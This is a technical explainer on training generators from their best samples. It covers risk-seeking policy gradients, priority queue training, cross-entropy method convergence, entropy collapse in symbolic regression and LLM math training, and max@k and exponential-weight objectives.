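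Their proof assumes that every output has a separate logit, but a neural network's weights affect all outputs at once, and discarding the bad results can then do harm. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, a single parameter sets the probability p of a risky action in two equally likely situations. The action gains 10 in one situation and loses 100 in the other, so the average reward is −45p. The mean objective correctly drives p to zero. Without the below-average terms, p settles at 1/11, for an average loss of about 4.1. The top-quantile objective with ε = 0.05 would raise p to 0.1, the point at which the gain of 10 fills the top 5 per cent. If p started above 0.1, the gradient would be zero and p would stay where it was.

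Despite this counterexample, the remedy worked in at least one network. Mei and Osband also trained a network on handwritten digits after first teaching it to give the same wrong answer for every image. The final error grew with the amount of false training under ordinary policy gradients but stayed flat under their method.

### Amplifying a discovery and making one

All these calculations use the exact gradient, which includes C even if it has never been sampled. A real algorithm has to estimate the gradient from a batch. If C has a probability of 0.01, it is missing from a batch of 100 about 37 per cent of the time. The best five samples are then all copies of A, which is a tail barrier, so the gradient is zero. No other weighting of the samples could favour C directly either, because C isn't among them.

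When C appears once in a batch of 100, it is the only sample with a non-zero weight. Under the mean objective with the average reward as the baseline, the same sample would account for about 6.5 per cent of the total absolute weight. One top-quantile update with a step size of 1 makes C about 15 per cent more probable, so it is more likely to appear in the next batch and be reinforced again.

The method therefore makes good outputs more likely once they have been sampled, but it does not direct the search towards new ones. Larger batches help with moderately rare outputs, and a batch of 1,000 would almost always include C. But if the best formula has a probability of one in ten million, a run of 2 million samples has only an 18 per cent chance of producing it, whichever objective is used for training. A novelty-seeking method would favour outputs or regions that the generator has rarely tried,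 whatever their scores, but the top-quantile objective does not. The entropy bonus comes closest, but it only spreads out the probabilities, without using any information about where a better formula might be.

Amplification can still help a search find answers that random sampling would rarely find, provided that partial successes lead towards them. For example, one of the test formulas used by Petersen and colleagues is the square root, but the library for that test has no square-root token and no constants. The network therefore has to write something like exp(x/(x+x) · log x), which takes nine tokens from a library of nine. Choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce that sequence about once in 390 million attempts. Equivalent ways of writing it improve the odds somewhat, but 2 million random formulas would still usually miss it. The risk-seeking version found it in 96 of 100 runs,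 so it must usually have got there by reinforcing other formulas that scored well.

### Priority queue training

A risk-seeking policy gradient forgets a discovery as soon as the update is over, except for what the network has learned from it. Priority queue training keeps the discovery itself. Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, introduced it for writing short computer programs. The objective is the average log-probability of the K best distinct programs found so far, which form the queue:

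$$J_{\text{PQT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(\tau_k|\theta)$$

After each update the network writes new programs, and any that beat the worst program in the queue replace it. Every program in the queue has the same weight, so rewards affect only which programs get in. A high-scoring program that the network wrote once, a thousand batches ago, still contributes to every update until the network finds K better ones. Abolafia and colleagues used a queue of K = 10 programs. They found that the network memorised a very small queue too easily, and that a large one diluted the training set with bad programs.

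The test language has only eight commands, and every program was 100 characters long, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible programs. Each method had 25 runs on each of 26 tasks, such as reversing a list, and could try up to 20 million programs per run. Priority queue training found a program that passed all the training tests in an average of 13.0 of the 25 runs, compared with 8.6 for a genetic algorithm, 3.3 for the mean objective and 2.5 for random search. Many of these programs failed further test cases, and priority queue training found one that passed those too in an average of 5.7 runs.

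Abolafia and colleagues were surprised that such a simple method worked. They suggest that the queue saves progress, as in hill climbing, while the network explores. They also note that random search in their programming language can find programs with a non-zero reward. Otherwise, the queue could fill with programs that all score zero, and the network would have nothing useful to imitate.

### Results on the Nguyen benchmarks

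Petersen and colleagues compared the three training objectives on the Nguyen benchmarks, a standard set of 12 formulas, most with a dataset of 20 points. All three versions used the same type of network, restrictions on formulas and reward. They ran each version with 100 random seeds per formula and allowed 2 million formula evaluations per run. A run succeeded only if its best formula was algebraically equivalent to the one that had generated the data.

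| Formula | Risk-seeking | Priority queue | Mean objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: x³ + x² + x | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 2: x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 99% | 47% |
| 3: x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 86% | 4% |
| 4: x⁶ + x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | 100% | 93% | 1% |
| 5: sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 | 72% | 73% | 5% |
| 6: sin(x) + sin(x + x²) | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 7: log(x + 1) + log(x² + 1) | 35% | 41% | 3% |
| 8: √x | 96% | 21% | 5% |
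| 9: sin(x) + sin(y²) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10: 2 sin(x)cos(y) | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| 11: xʸ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12: x⁴ − x³ + y²/2 − y | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 83.6% | 75.2% | 46.7% |

With the mean objective, the neural network did worse than ordinary genetic programming, which averaged 60.1 per cent, so the change of objective put the network ahead. The gain was uneven. On five formulas the mean objective matched the risk-seeking version or came within one percentage point of it, while four others (3, 4, 5 and 8) account for about 80 per cent of the difference in the averages. Across the first four formulas, each of which adds one more power of x, the mean objective's success rate falls from 96 to 1 per cent while the risk-seeking version's stays at 100.

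The advantage over priority queue training is much less secure. Three quarters of it comes from one formula, the square root. Without that formula, the averages would be 82.5 per cent for the risk-seeking version and 80.1 for priority queue training, which was also slightly ahead on formulas 5 and 7. On a set of four harder variants, the averages were 59.0 per cent for the risk-seeking version, 40.5 for priority queue training and 0.2 for the mean objective, but again most of the gap between the first two comes from a single formula, sin(x²)cos(x) − 2. Learning only from the best samples, which both methods do, seems to matter more than their differences. When rewards are noisy, though, keeping old samples in the queue for a long time becomes a disadvantage.

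On five variants with decimal constants, which a numerical optimiser could fit, the average recovery rates were 100, 98 and 88 per cent. Training on the mean objective recovered four of the five formulas every time, so the choice of objective matters less when the search is easier.

Petersen and colleagues chose the settings for each method by searching 81 combinations on formulas 7 and 10. For the risk-seeking version, they tried selected fractions of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 and batches of 250, 500 and 1,000. They chose 0.05 and 1,000, which are both at the edge of the range they tried, so a smaller fraction or a larger batch might have done better. With batches of 1,000, a full run makes 2,000 updates. The separate search for the mean objective led to a learning rate one fifth as large, so the comparison uses settings tuned for each method.

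### Reward distributions on the square root

Petersen and colleagues also tracked the rewards of whole batches during training on the square root. At the end, the generator trained on the mean objective had the higher average reward, but the risk-seeking generator had the higher average among its top 5 per cent, and its best formula was better. The final formula's average test error, as a fraction of the spread in the data, was 0.003 for the risk-seeking version and 0.125 for the mean objective.

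The top 5 per cent also stopped improving early in training under the mean objective, but kept improving until the end under the risk-seeking objective. Each method did better on the quantity it was optimising. One would expect the early plateau if passable formulas were crowding out rare good ones, as A crowds out C in the three-output example. But the experiment did not track the probability of the correct formula, so the link to self-trapping is an inference.

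### The ablations

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Petersen and colleagues removed the risk-seeking objective, the entropy bonus and the restrictions on which formulas the network may write, both one at a time and in combination. No single removal was catastrophic, but some combinations caused a large drop in recovery. This suggests that the parts can partly compensate for one another. For instance, restrictions that rule out many useless formulas reduce the need for the risk-seeking objective.

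The ablation without risk-seeking keeps the settings tuned for the risk-seeking version, except that it sets ε to 1 and adds a moving-average baseline. The mean-objective column in the table comes from a separate experiment with its own settings, so its 46.7 per cent is the fairer comparison.

### Where new formulas come from

If the objective only amplifies the best samples, variety has to come from elsewhere. In this system, it comes from the network's random sampling, its starting distribution and the entropy bonus. *Improving exploration in policy gradient search* (Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) found problems with the last two.

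The entropy bonus adds up the entropy at every token position with equal weight. As training goes on, most of the remaining entropy is in the later tokens, and the bonus does little to preserve entropy in the earlier ones. On formula 7, the entropy of the first token dropped towards zero early in training. The first token is the outermost operation, so a network that always begins with + will never produce a formula that begins with exp. Landajuela and colleagues call this "early commitment" and countered it by giving the first token's entropy the largest weight and shrinking the weight by a constant factor at each later position.

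The starting distribution was also skewed. If the network is at first equally likely to choose a two-input operation, a one-input operation or a variable, the expected length of a formula is infinite. In practice, nearly every early formula reached the maximum length. Landajuela and colleagues added a mild preference for intermediate lengths, which the network could learn to override. With both changes, average recovery on the Nguyen formulas rose from 83.8 to 88.4 per cent, and average training steps fell from 593 to 429. The risk-seeking objective stayed the same, so the improvement came from better exploration.

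Mundhenk, Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Regression via Neural-Guided Genetic Programming Population Seeding*, went further by also training the network on formulas it did not generate. Their system uses each batch from the network as the starting population for genetic programming. Over about 25 generations, mutation and crossover can produce candidates that the network would rarely generate. The system then adds the best of these to the network's own formulas in the training batch.

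On 37 problems, each method had the same budget of 2 million evaluations. This hybrid recovered 74.9 per cent of formulas, compared with 45.2 per cent for the risk-seeking network alone and 63.6 per cent for genetic programming alone, restarted regularly from random formulas. The network was weak mainly on problems outside the Nguyen set. On 22 new problems of varied difficulty, it recovered 30.4 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for genetic programming alone and 71.1 per cent for the hybrid.

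Further ablations separate the effect of finding good formulas from the effect of amplifying them. When genetic programming ran on the network's formulas but the network learned only from its own samples, recovery was 66.3 per cent. When the network did not learn at all, recovery was 65.9 per cent, the same within the margin of error. Training helped only when the network could learn from the formulas genetic programming found. These runs used priority queue training, but the risk-seeking objective also cannot amplify a good formula until one has been found.

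When genetic programming supplied the candidates, the choice of objective hardly mattered. Recovery was 74.9 per cent with priority queue training, 74.3 with the mean objective and 74.0 with the risk-seeking objective, differences within the margin of error. Removing the entropy bonus also made little difference. These results don't quite show that the mean objective works as well as the others, because the hybrid selects the best formulas from genetic programming before applying any objective. Even the version trained on the mean objective therefore learned from a batch enriched with top scorers.

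## Why the generator narrows

Probabilities sum to one, so training that makes the best samples more common makes other outputs rarer. This loss of variety, or narrowing, has two causes. Selection removes low-scoring outputs by design, and random sampling favours outputs that happened to appear in a batch over equally good ones that did not.

### Repeated truncation

Suppose a round of training could refit the generator exactly to its selected fraction. Every output below the threshold would drop to zero probability, and every other output would become 1/ε times as probable. The next round would do the same to the new distribution. If no scores tie, the probabilities after t rounds are

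$$p_t(\tau) = \begin{cases} p_0(\tau)/\varepsilon^{t} & \text{if } \tau \text{ is in the top } \varepsilon^{t} \text{ of the original distribution} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ε = 0.05, only the top 1 in 8,000 of the original distribution remains after three rounds, and only the top 1 in 3.2 million after five. If all outputs were equally probable at the start, each round would lower the entropy by log 20, or about 3.0 nats, and raise the KL divergence from the original generator by the same amount.

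The surviving outputs keep their relative probabilities. If one was a thousand times rarer than another at the start, it still is after ten rounds. An output the original generator could never produce stays impossible. Exact truncation is therefore just an efficient way to sample the original generator's highest-scoring outputs.

No real algorithm can do this, because it works from only a batch of samples. If it keeps 50 of 1,000 samples, a generator refitted exactly to those 50 could never produce anything else. A useful generator has to give some probability to similar outputs it has not yet sampled, and how it does so affects how fast it narrows.

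### The cross-entropy method on a slope

The cross-entropy method is a simple algorithm that refits a generator to its best samples. According to *Cross-Entropy method*, R. Rubinstein developed it for simulating rare events, and it later became an optimisation method that treats very good solutions as the rare events. Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *Online variants of the cross-entropy method*, set out the basic version. It draws N samples, sorts them by score, fits new parameters to the best fraction, and mixes these with the old parameters:

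$$p_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,p_t + \alpha\,p'$$

Here p′ stands for the newly fitted parameters and α is a smoothing factor. Setting α to 1 gives a full refit.

For a problem with one numerical variable x, the generator can be a Gaussian, or bell curve. Suppose the reward rises in a straight line with x. The top 5 per cent of a Gaussian begins 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. With z = 1.645 and φ(z) the height of the standard bell curve at that point, the selected samples have

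$$\text{mean shift } m = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\varepsilon} = 2.06, \qquad \text{standard deviation } s = \sqrt{1 + zm - m^2} = 0.37$$

both measured in standard deviations of the current Gaussian. Each full refit therefore moves the mean by 2.06 current standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.37 of its previous value. The next move is then only 0.37 times as long.

| Round | Mean, in initial standard deviations | Standard deviation |
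|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 3.11 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 3.22 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 0.007 |
| Limit | 3.28 | 0 |

The mean's moves form a geometric series that sums to m/(1 − s), or about 3.3 initial standard deviations. If the slope continues for ten standard deviations, the method stops a third of the way up, however many rounds it runs. A steeper slope makes no difference, because the method uses only the order of the scores. Keeping more samples lowers the limit. With ε = 0.5, the standard deviation shrinks more slowly, to 0.60 of its previous value each round, but the mean moves only 0.80 initial standard deviations in the first round and at most 2.0 in total.

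Natural selection has the same property. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes the distance a population moves in a given direction as the strength of selection multiplied by the variance in that direction. Strong selection reduces that variance, which slows further movement.

The Gaussian's shape partly causes the early stop. Three rounds of exact truncation would leave a distribution with a mean of about 3.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.23, compared with 3.11 and 0.05 for the refitted Gaussian. The selected samples have a long upper tail, but a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation has a much thinner one. Each refit therefore discards some of the high-scoring outputs that the next round would have selected.

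*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial, attributes the problem to the cross-entropy method measuring the spread of the selected samples around their own mean. On a slope, this always shrinks the variance in the uphill direction, so the search is prone to premature convergence, particularly when it keeps few samples. CMA-ES, which also samples from a Gaussian and keeps the best samples, measures the spread around the old mean, so the distance the samples have moved counts as spread too. With ε = 0.05, this calculation would make the standard deviation 2.1 times as large instead of 0.37 times. In practice, CMA-ES blends the new estimate with older ones. According to the tutorial, the choice of mean matters much less when a large population starts with a large variance.

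A cruder remedy is to add noise, which Szita and Lőrincz list among the extensions of the cross-entropy method. If every refit adds a fixed variance v, the standard deviation on the slope settles at about 1.08√v instead of falling to zero, and the mean keeps climbing by about 2.2√v per round for as long as the slope continues.

### Gradient steps and full refits

A risk-seeking policy gradient takes a small step after each batch instead of refitting the generator, and on the slope this reverses the effect on spread. If the reward is x itself, the top-quantile objective for a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

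$$J_{0.05} = \mu + 2.06\,\sigma$$

The risk-seeking gradient increases σ as well as μ, because a wider distribution has a better top 5 per cent. As in CMA-ES, a small step measures the spread of the selected samples around the old mean, where it is large. A full refit first moves the mean to the middle of the selected samples and measures their spread there, where it is small, so the distribution narrows. Taking many steps on one batch with fixed weights approaches a weighted refit, so the narrowing returns.

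At a peak, the gradient reduces the spread only weakly. If the reward is −x² and the Gaussian is already centred on zero, a refit to the best 5 per cent would shrink σ to 0.036 of its value. The derivative of the top-quantile objective with respect to σ, however, is only about −0.0026σ, compared with −2σ for the mean objective. It is small because the best 5 per cent are already so close to the peak that a narrower distribution would hardly raise their rewards.

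The top-quantile objective therefore does not require a narrow generator. It reaches its maximum once the best output fills the selected 5 per cent of the probability, and the other 95 per cent can be spread over any outputs. In the earlier example with three outputs, entropy rose from 0.36 to 0.63 nats while the probability of the excellent output grew from 1 to 5 per cent. When a network trained on this objective loses variety, part of the cause is probably large or repeated steps, parameters shared between outputs, or the randomness of the batches.

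### Freezing on one answer

The proofs that selection can end at a non-optimal point concern the cross-entropy method on strings of symbols. Costa and colleagues published the basic result in *Convergence properties of the cross-entropy method for discrete optimization* (2007). In the version that Szita and Lőrincz restate, the generator writes a string of zeros and ones, with a separate probability of a one at each position. If the smoothing factor α is constant, each probability converges to 0 or 1, so the generator ends up writing a single string. A small enough α brings the probability of ever sampling the optimal string arbitrarily close to 1, but always below 1.

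Szita and Lőrincz describe the process as a "trapped random walk". For example, let p be the probability of a one at a position that has no effect on the reward. Selection leaves p unchanged on average, but the share of ones among the k selected samples varies by chance, so p changes randomly from round to round. The product p(1 − p), which measures the remaining variety, falls on average by a fraction α²/k per round. With full refits (α = 1) and 50 selected samples, the loss is 2 per cent per round, which halves the variety about every 34 rounds. Once p reaches 0 or 1, every sample has the same value at that position, so p can't change again.

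Smaller steps help because useful progress per round is roughly proportional to α, while the loss from chance is proportional to α². Cutting α from 1 to 0.1 makes learning about ten times slower but reduces the loss from chance per round a hundredfold.

Wu and Kolonko, in *Asymptotic Properties of a Generalized Cross Entropy Optimization Algorithm* (2014), extend the result to larger alphabets and to rules about which symbols may follow one another. They prove that with constant smoothing, after a finite number of rounds, the algorithm draws only copies of one solution, not necessarily an optimal one. They compare this to genetic drift, the random loss of variants from a population. With constant smoothing, the chance of ever sampling an optimal solution is below 1, although larger batches or smaller steps bring it closer to 1. If the steps shrink fast enough over time, the algorithm is guaranteed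 to sample an optimal solution eventually. They could not show that the generator then settles on that solution, but it doesn't need to if the search stores its best result.

These theorems do not apply directly to a neural network that generates formulas, because they assume a separate probability for each position and equal weights for all selected samples. The smoothed update is also a form of natural gradient, which rescales each step by how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. By contrast, ordinary gradient steps on the logits get smaller as a probability approaches 0 or 1, which slows the final collapse.

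### Weights that are never negative

Chance has a stronger effect when all the weights in an update are positive or zero. Suppose every output has a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. With a baseline of 1, every weight is zero and the generator does not change. With no baseline, every weight is 1, and each update shifts probability to the outputs in the batch from those the generator did not draw. The gradient averaged over all possible batches is zero in both cases, but training follows only one sequence of batches, and an output drawn early becomes more likely to be drawn again.

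Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this "committal" behaviour. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two options with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, the weights were 2 and 1, so choosing even the worse option made it more probable. The expected gradient always pointed towards the better option, but over 100 runs of 200 steps, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs ended on the worse one for three increasing step sizes.

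The baseline can affect which option a policy settles on even when gradient variance is unchanged, so noisier gradients are not the explanation. Chung and colleagues also used three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and compared baselines half a unit below and half a unit above the variance-minimising baseline. These two baselines produce gradient estimates with exactly the same variance. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best option, while all 15 with the higher one reached the best, though sometimes more slowly. Even with the variance-minimising baseline, some runs settled on the second-best option.

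Both experiments used the natural gradient, as do the proofs that training can fail permanently. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) explains how this happens when all rewards are positive and there is no baseline. If the agent draws inferior options t times in a row, the probability of drawing the best one shrinks exponentially in t, fast enough that there is a positive chance of never drawing it again. Subtracting the current average reward as a baseline prevents this. With suitable step sizes, the agent then reaches the best option with probability 1, and its expected shortfall after t updates is at most proportional to 1/t. The variance of the gradient estimate is unbounded with or without this baseline, so the paper concludes that the baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive. For ordinary policy gradients, Chung and colleagues prove a favourable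 result, so the danger there is more likely slow progress than permanent failure.

The top-quantile estimator also has no negative weights, so its update favours the batch as a whole over everything outside it. Subtracting the batch's average weight from each sample's weight removes this effect and, for a fixed threshold, leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

Even without centring, the top-quantile estimator is safer than the two-option experiment suggests, because it gives weight only to samples that score above the threshold. But the generator can still narrow to the first good outputs it draws, before it has drawn better or equally good ones.

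### Language models trained only on correct answers

Language models trained on mathematics usually get a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one. Developers can train them on the correct answers alone, so the weights are again never negative. Unlike the top-quantile objective, this method keeps every correct answer, however many there are, and does not subtract a threshold. It is still the closest large-scale test of learning only from successes.

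In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves of the training signal separately. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to make its correct answers more probable and another only to make its wrong answers less probable. Both copies were trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem at each step. They then measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for k up to 256.

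Training on correct answers alone raised pass@1, but for k above 8, pass@k fell below the original model's. Entropy on test problems dropped quickly, and accuracy rose fast, then levelled off. Training on wrong answers alone kept entropy close to its original level and improved pass@k over nearly the whole range, often matching or beating the standard algorithms PPO and GRPO, which use both kinds of answer. On a second model, Qwen3-4B, training on wrong answers alone gave a pass@1 of 94.0 per cent and a pass@64 of 98.0 per cent on the MATH test set, compared with 93.9 and 98.2 for GRPO. Training on correct answers alone did not improve that model.

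The effect of an update on a single token choice suggests why the generator narrows. Suppose the model can write token a, b or c, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and picks a. If the answer is correct, the update changes the three logits in the proportions +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. Token b's logit falls the most, even if b would also have led to a correct answer. If the answer is wrong, the signs reverse, so a's logit falls and those of b and c rise in proportion to their probabilities.

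This rule also explains an apparent conflict with the earlier three-output example, in which penalties on bad outputs made the best output rarer. A penalty moves probability to the other outputs in proportion to how common they already are. Penalising a common output therefore increases variety, while penalising a rare one mostly raises the probability of whatever already dominates. So penalties on failures should protect variety best on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

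Later results limit how far the finding generalises. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) confirms that entropy falls quickly when a model trains on correct answers alone and stays higher when it trains on wrong answers alone. But on Qwen2.5-7B-MATH, training on wrong answers alone gave a pass@32 only comparable to that of DAPO, a standard algorithm that uses both. The paper concludes that the larger benefit is limited to certain models. It also reports that using either kind of answer alone harms reasoning.

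Researchers can easily miss the loss of variety if they measure only average accuracy. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested RAFT, which samples several answers per problem and trains the model to imitate the correct ones. Their improved version, RAFT++, limits how far each update can move the model. They sampled four answers per problem and measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

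| Method | Trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Correct answers | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Correct answers | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Both | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Both | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Both | 56.3% | 28.4% |

On this measure, RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO and beat the other two methods that use wrong answers. It also learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 to 200 iterations, before GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute RAFT++'s slowdown to the rapid fall in entropy, which limits exploration. Their accuracy figure averages over 16 attempts per problem, so it corresponds to pass@1 and would not show a loss at larger k. Zhu and colleagues also found gains at pass@1 from training on correct answers alone.

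Training on wrong answers does not always help. Xiong and colleagues found that it could seriously harm performance when every sampled answer to a problem was wrong. They attribute most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to ignoring such problems. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a problem from the reward of each answer, so when all the answers are wrong, each is left with zero.

### Early commitment

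Generators that write one token at a time narrow unevenly. Landajuela and colleagues observed early commitment, in which the first token loses its entropy before the later ones. One likely reason is that every selected formula updates the same first-token distribution, so if most of them happen to start with +, their updates add up. The distribution for the tenth token depends on the nine before it, so each of its many versions gets only a few updates per batch.

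Their remedy shrinks the entropy bonus by a factor γ at each later position. In the best setting that also included their length preference, γ was 0.7 and the overall coefficient was 0.03, compared with 0.005 for the ordinary bonus. This made the bonus six times as strong as the ordinary one for the first token, but weaker from the seventh token onwards. The weighted bonus alone raised recovery from 83.8 to 86.0 per cent, and the length preference alone raised it to 84.0. Together they raised it to 88.4 per cent, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. The best formulas also became shorter, averaging 14.1 tokens instead of 19.9.

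Language models have a similar problem. According to *R^3* (2026), their entropy collapses early in training, which limits exploration and makes performance level off too soon. The paper also cites evidence that a small set of high-entropy "forking tokens" disproportionately affects the variety of the model's reasoning. These tokens can occur anywhere in an answer, so a bonus that depends only on position would miss many of them.

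### Entropy bonuses and diversity filters

An entropy bonus counteracts narrowing whatever its cause. When the objective is the mean score plus β times the entropy of the whole output distribution, the optimal generator gives each output a probability proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the output's score. With β = 0.005, an output that scores 0.01 more than another is 7.4 times as probable, and one that scores 0.1 more is almost 500 million times as probable. A bonus of this size preserves variety among outputs with nearly equal scores but does little for outputs that score clearly worse. In symbolic regression, the bonus covers only the selected formulas and adds up entropies token by token, so exp(R/β) is only a rough guide to its effect.

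The entropy bonus can also help when there is no sampling noise. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another, using the exact gradient of the mean objective. About 25 per cent of random starting points led to the lesser reward. Adding an entropy bonus and gradually reducing it during training brought this to zero. The objective was almost flat around the inferior solution, so its gradient did little to move the agent away until the bonus created many directions of improvement. In simulated robot tasks, the benefit of more random behaviour varied from one environment to another.

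Entropy bonuses spread probability regardless of what the generator has already produced. Another approach is to stop rewarding outputs that have become common. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) analyses a simplified model of reasoning in which RAFT and PPO both amplify paths that are already likely. It proposes discarding any sampled path whose probability exceeds a cap, so that training shifts to the less common correct paths. In the small-step analysis, every valid path ends up with a probability of at least the cap.

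Molecule design uses diversity filters for a similar purpose. Here the generator writes molecules as strings of characters, and a scoring function predicts properties such as how strongly each molecule binds to a protein. Augmented Hill-Climb trains the generator on only the top-scoring molecules in each batch, so it closely resembles the risk-seeking policy gradient. Without a countermeasure, the generator can fill its batches with minor variations on one successful molecule. A diversity filter records the molecules found so far, often grouped by their core ring structure. Once a group is full, the filter lowers the reward for any further member, commonly to zero.

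The filter affects training by changing which formulas are selected. Suppose the best formula in the earlier batch of ten, with a reward of 0.95, belonged to a full group. Its reward would drop to zero, and the three selected formulas would be those with rewards of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. The threshold would fall from 0.60 to 0.50, and the weights would be 0.20, 0.10 and 0. With the repeated formula excluded, the update would favour the 0.70 and 0.60 formulas more strongly than before.

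The filter does little harm in a search, because the search has already stored the best output and uses the generator only to find others. It is less suitable when the trained generator is the product. A language model that answers each question once should give its best answer every time, and a penalty for repetition would push it towards a worse one.

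## Related objectives that favour the best samples in language models

People who use language models on hard problems often draw several answers and keep the best, so the expectation problem applies here too. If a scoring function picks the answer, the relevant measure is max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples. When rewards are either 0 or 1, max@k is the same as pass@k. Since 2025, researchers have published several methods that train language models directly on these quantities or on other objectives that give extra weight to high rewards.

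### Weights by rank

Let u be an output's rank among everything the generator could produce, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let Q(u) be the reward at that rank. Three of the objectives are then weighted averages of the same rewards:

$$J = \int_0^1 w(u)\,Q(u)\,du$$

| Objective | Weight w(u) | Average rank under this weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1/2 |
| Top-quantile | 1/ε for u above 1−ε, otherwise 0 | 1 − ε/2 |
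| Max@k | k·u^(k−1) | k/(k+1) |

Max@k gives an output of rank u the weight k·u^(k−1), because the other k − 1 samples all rank lower with probability u^(k−1), and any of the k samples can be the best.

Setting the average ranks under the two objectives equal gives k = 2/ε − 1, so a selected fraction of ε = 0.05 roughly corresponds to k = 39. The top-quantile objective gives every rank in the top 5 per cent a weight of 20, whereas the max@39 weight rises from 5.6 at the threshold to 39 at the top. About 14 per cent of the total max@39 weight lies below the threshold.

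These weights apply to rewards in the objective. The weight that an output with reward r gets in the gradient is the sum of w over all reward levels up to r:

$$A(r) = \int_{r_{\min}}^{r} w(F(s))\,ds \;-\; \text{constant}$$

where F(s) is the share of outputs that score below s. For the mean objective this is the reward minus a baseline. For the top-quantile objective it is (r − q)/ε above the threshold and zero below, as derived earlier. For max@k it is k times the average amount by which r beats the best of k − 1 other samples.

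### Exponential weights

Another family of objectives uses the size of the reward instead of its rank. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, train on

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad A_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]} - 1\right)$$

where A is the weight of a sample in the gradient. As β approaches zero, the objective becomes the mean reward. As β grows without limit, it approaches the highest reward the generator can produce, and for large negative β it approaches the lowest.

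Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the relative weights as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β that works well on one task can be useless on another. With β = 2, an answer that scores 1 has 7.4 times the exponential factor of an answer that scores 0, but a lead of 0.01 increases the factor by only 2 per cent. The selected fraction ε needs no such adjustment, because the best 5 per cent of a batch are the same samples whatever the units of the reward.

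Jiang and colleagues tested the objective on a bandit problem, in which a generator repeatedly chooses among 100 options with fixed rewards. The rewards had two peaks, of 1.0 and 0.6, and the generator started out concentrated on the lower one. It stayed there with the mean objective and with β below 4, but reached the higher peak with β of 4 or more. They also proved that for any starting point there is a β above which a single update makes the best option more probable. In the earlier three-output example, the excellent output begins to gain probability at a β of about 3.2.

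A larger β is not always better. Jiang and colleagues prove that beyond some value, the gain of the best option per update shrinks as β rises, and the bandit runs with the largest β were slower. The reason is visible in the exact update for a softmax generator, which changes the logits by

$$\frac{\eta}{\beta}\,(p_\beta - p)$$

where η is the step size, p is the current distribution and p_β is the same distribution after multiplying each probability by exp(βR) and rescaling. Once β is large, p_β has nearly all its probability on the best option and can't change much more, while the factor 1/β keeps falling. A larger step size would offset this slowdown if the gradient were exact. With a real batch, a very large β also gives nearly all the positive weight to a single sample, which makes the update noisy.

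### Estimating the max@k gradient

A simple estimator for max@k draws k answers and weights all of them by the highest reward in the group. It therefore reinforces poor answers whenever they share a group with a good one, a serious flaw that Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call "hitchhiking" in *RSPO*.

Suppose 10 per cent of answers to a question are correct and k is 8. A correct answer always gets a weight of 1. A wrong answer gets the same weight if its group contains a correct one, which happens 52 per cent of the time. The generator can learn which answer was better only from the difference in average weight, which is 0.48. At k = 39, a wrong answer gets full weight 98 per cent of the time, and the difference falls to 0.02. The estimator is still right on average, because a constant added to every weight cancels out. Hitchhiking therefore adds noise without adding bias, but the noise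 can be much larger than the signal.

Zhang and colleagues remove the shared part by calculating what each answer contributes by itself. If w is the probability of a correct answer, the gradient of pass@k gives each correct answer a weight of

$$k\,(1-w)^{k-1}$$

and each wrong answer zero. The factor (1 − w)^(k−1) is the probability that k − 1 other answers are all wrong, in which case this one makes the difference. To estimate it without bias from n answers, of which c are correct, they count how many groups of k − 1 other answers contain no correct one:

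$$\binom{n-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

For continuous rewards, an answer's weight is its marginal contribution, which is the average amount it raises the maximum reward when added to k − 1 other answers.

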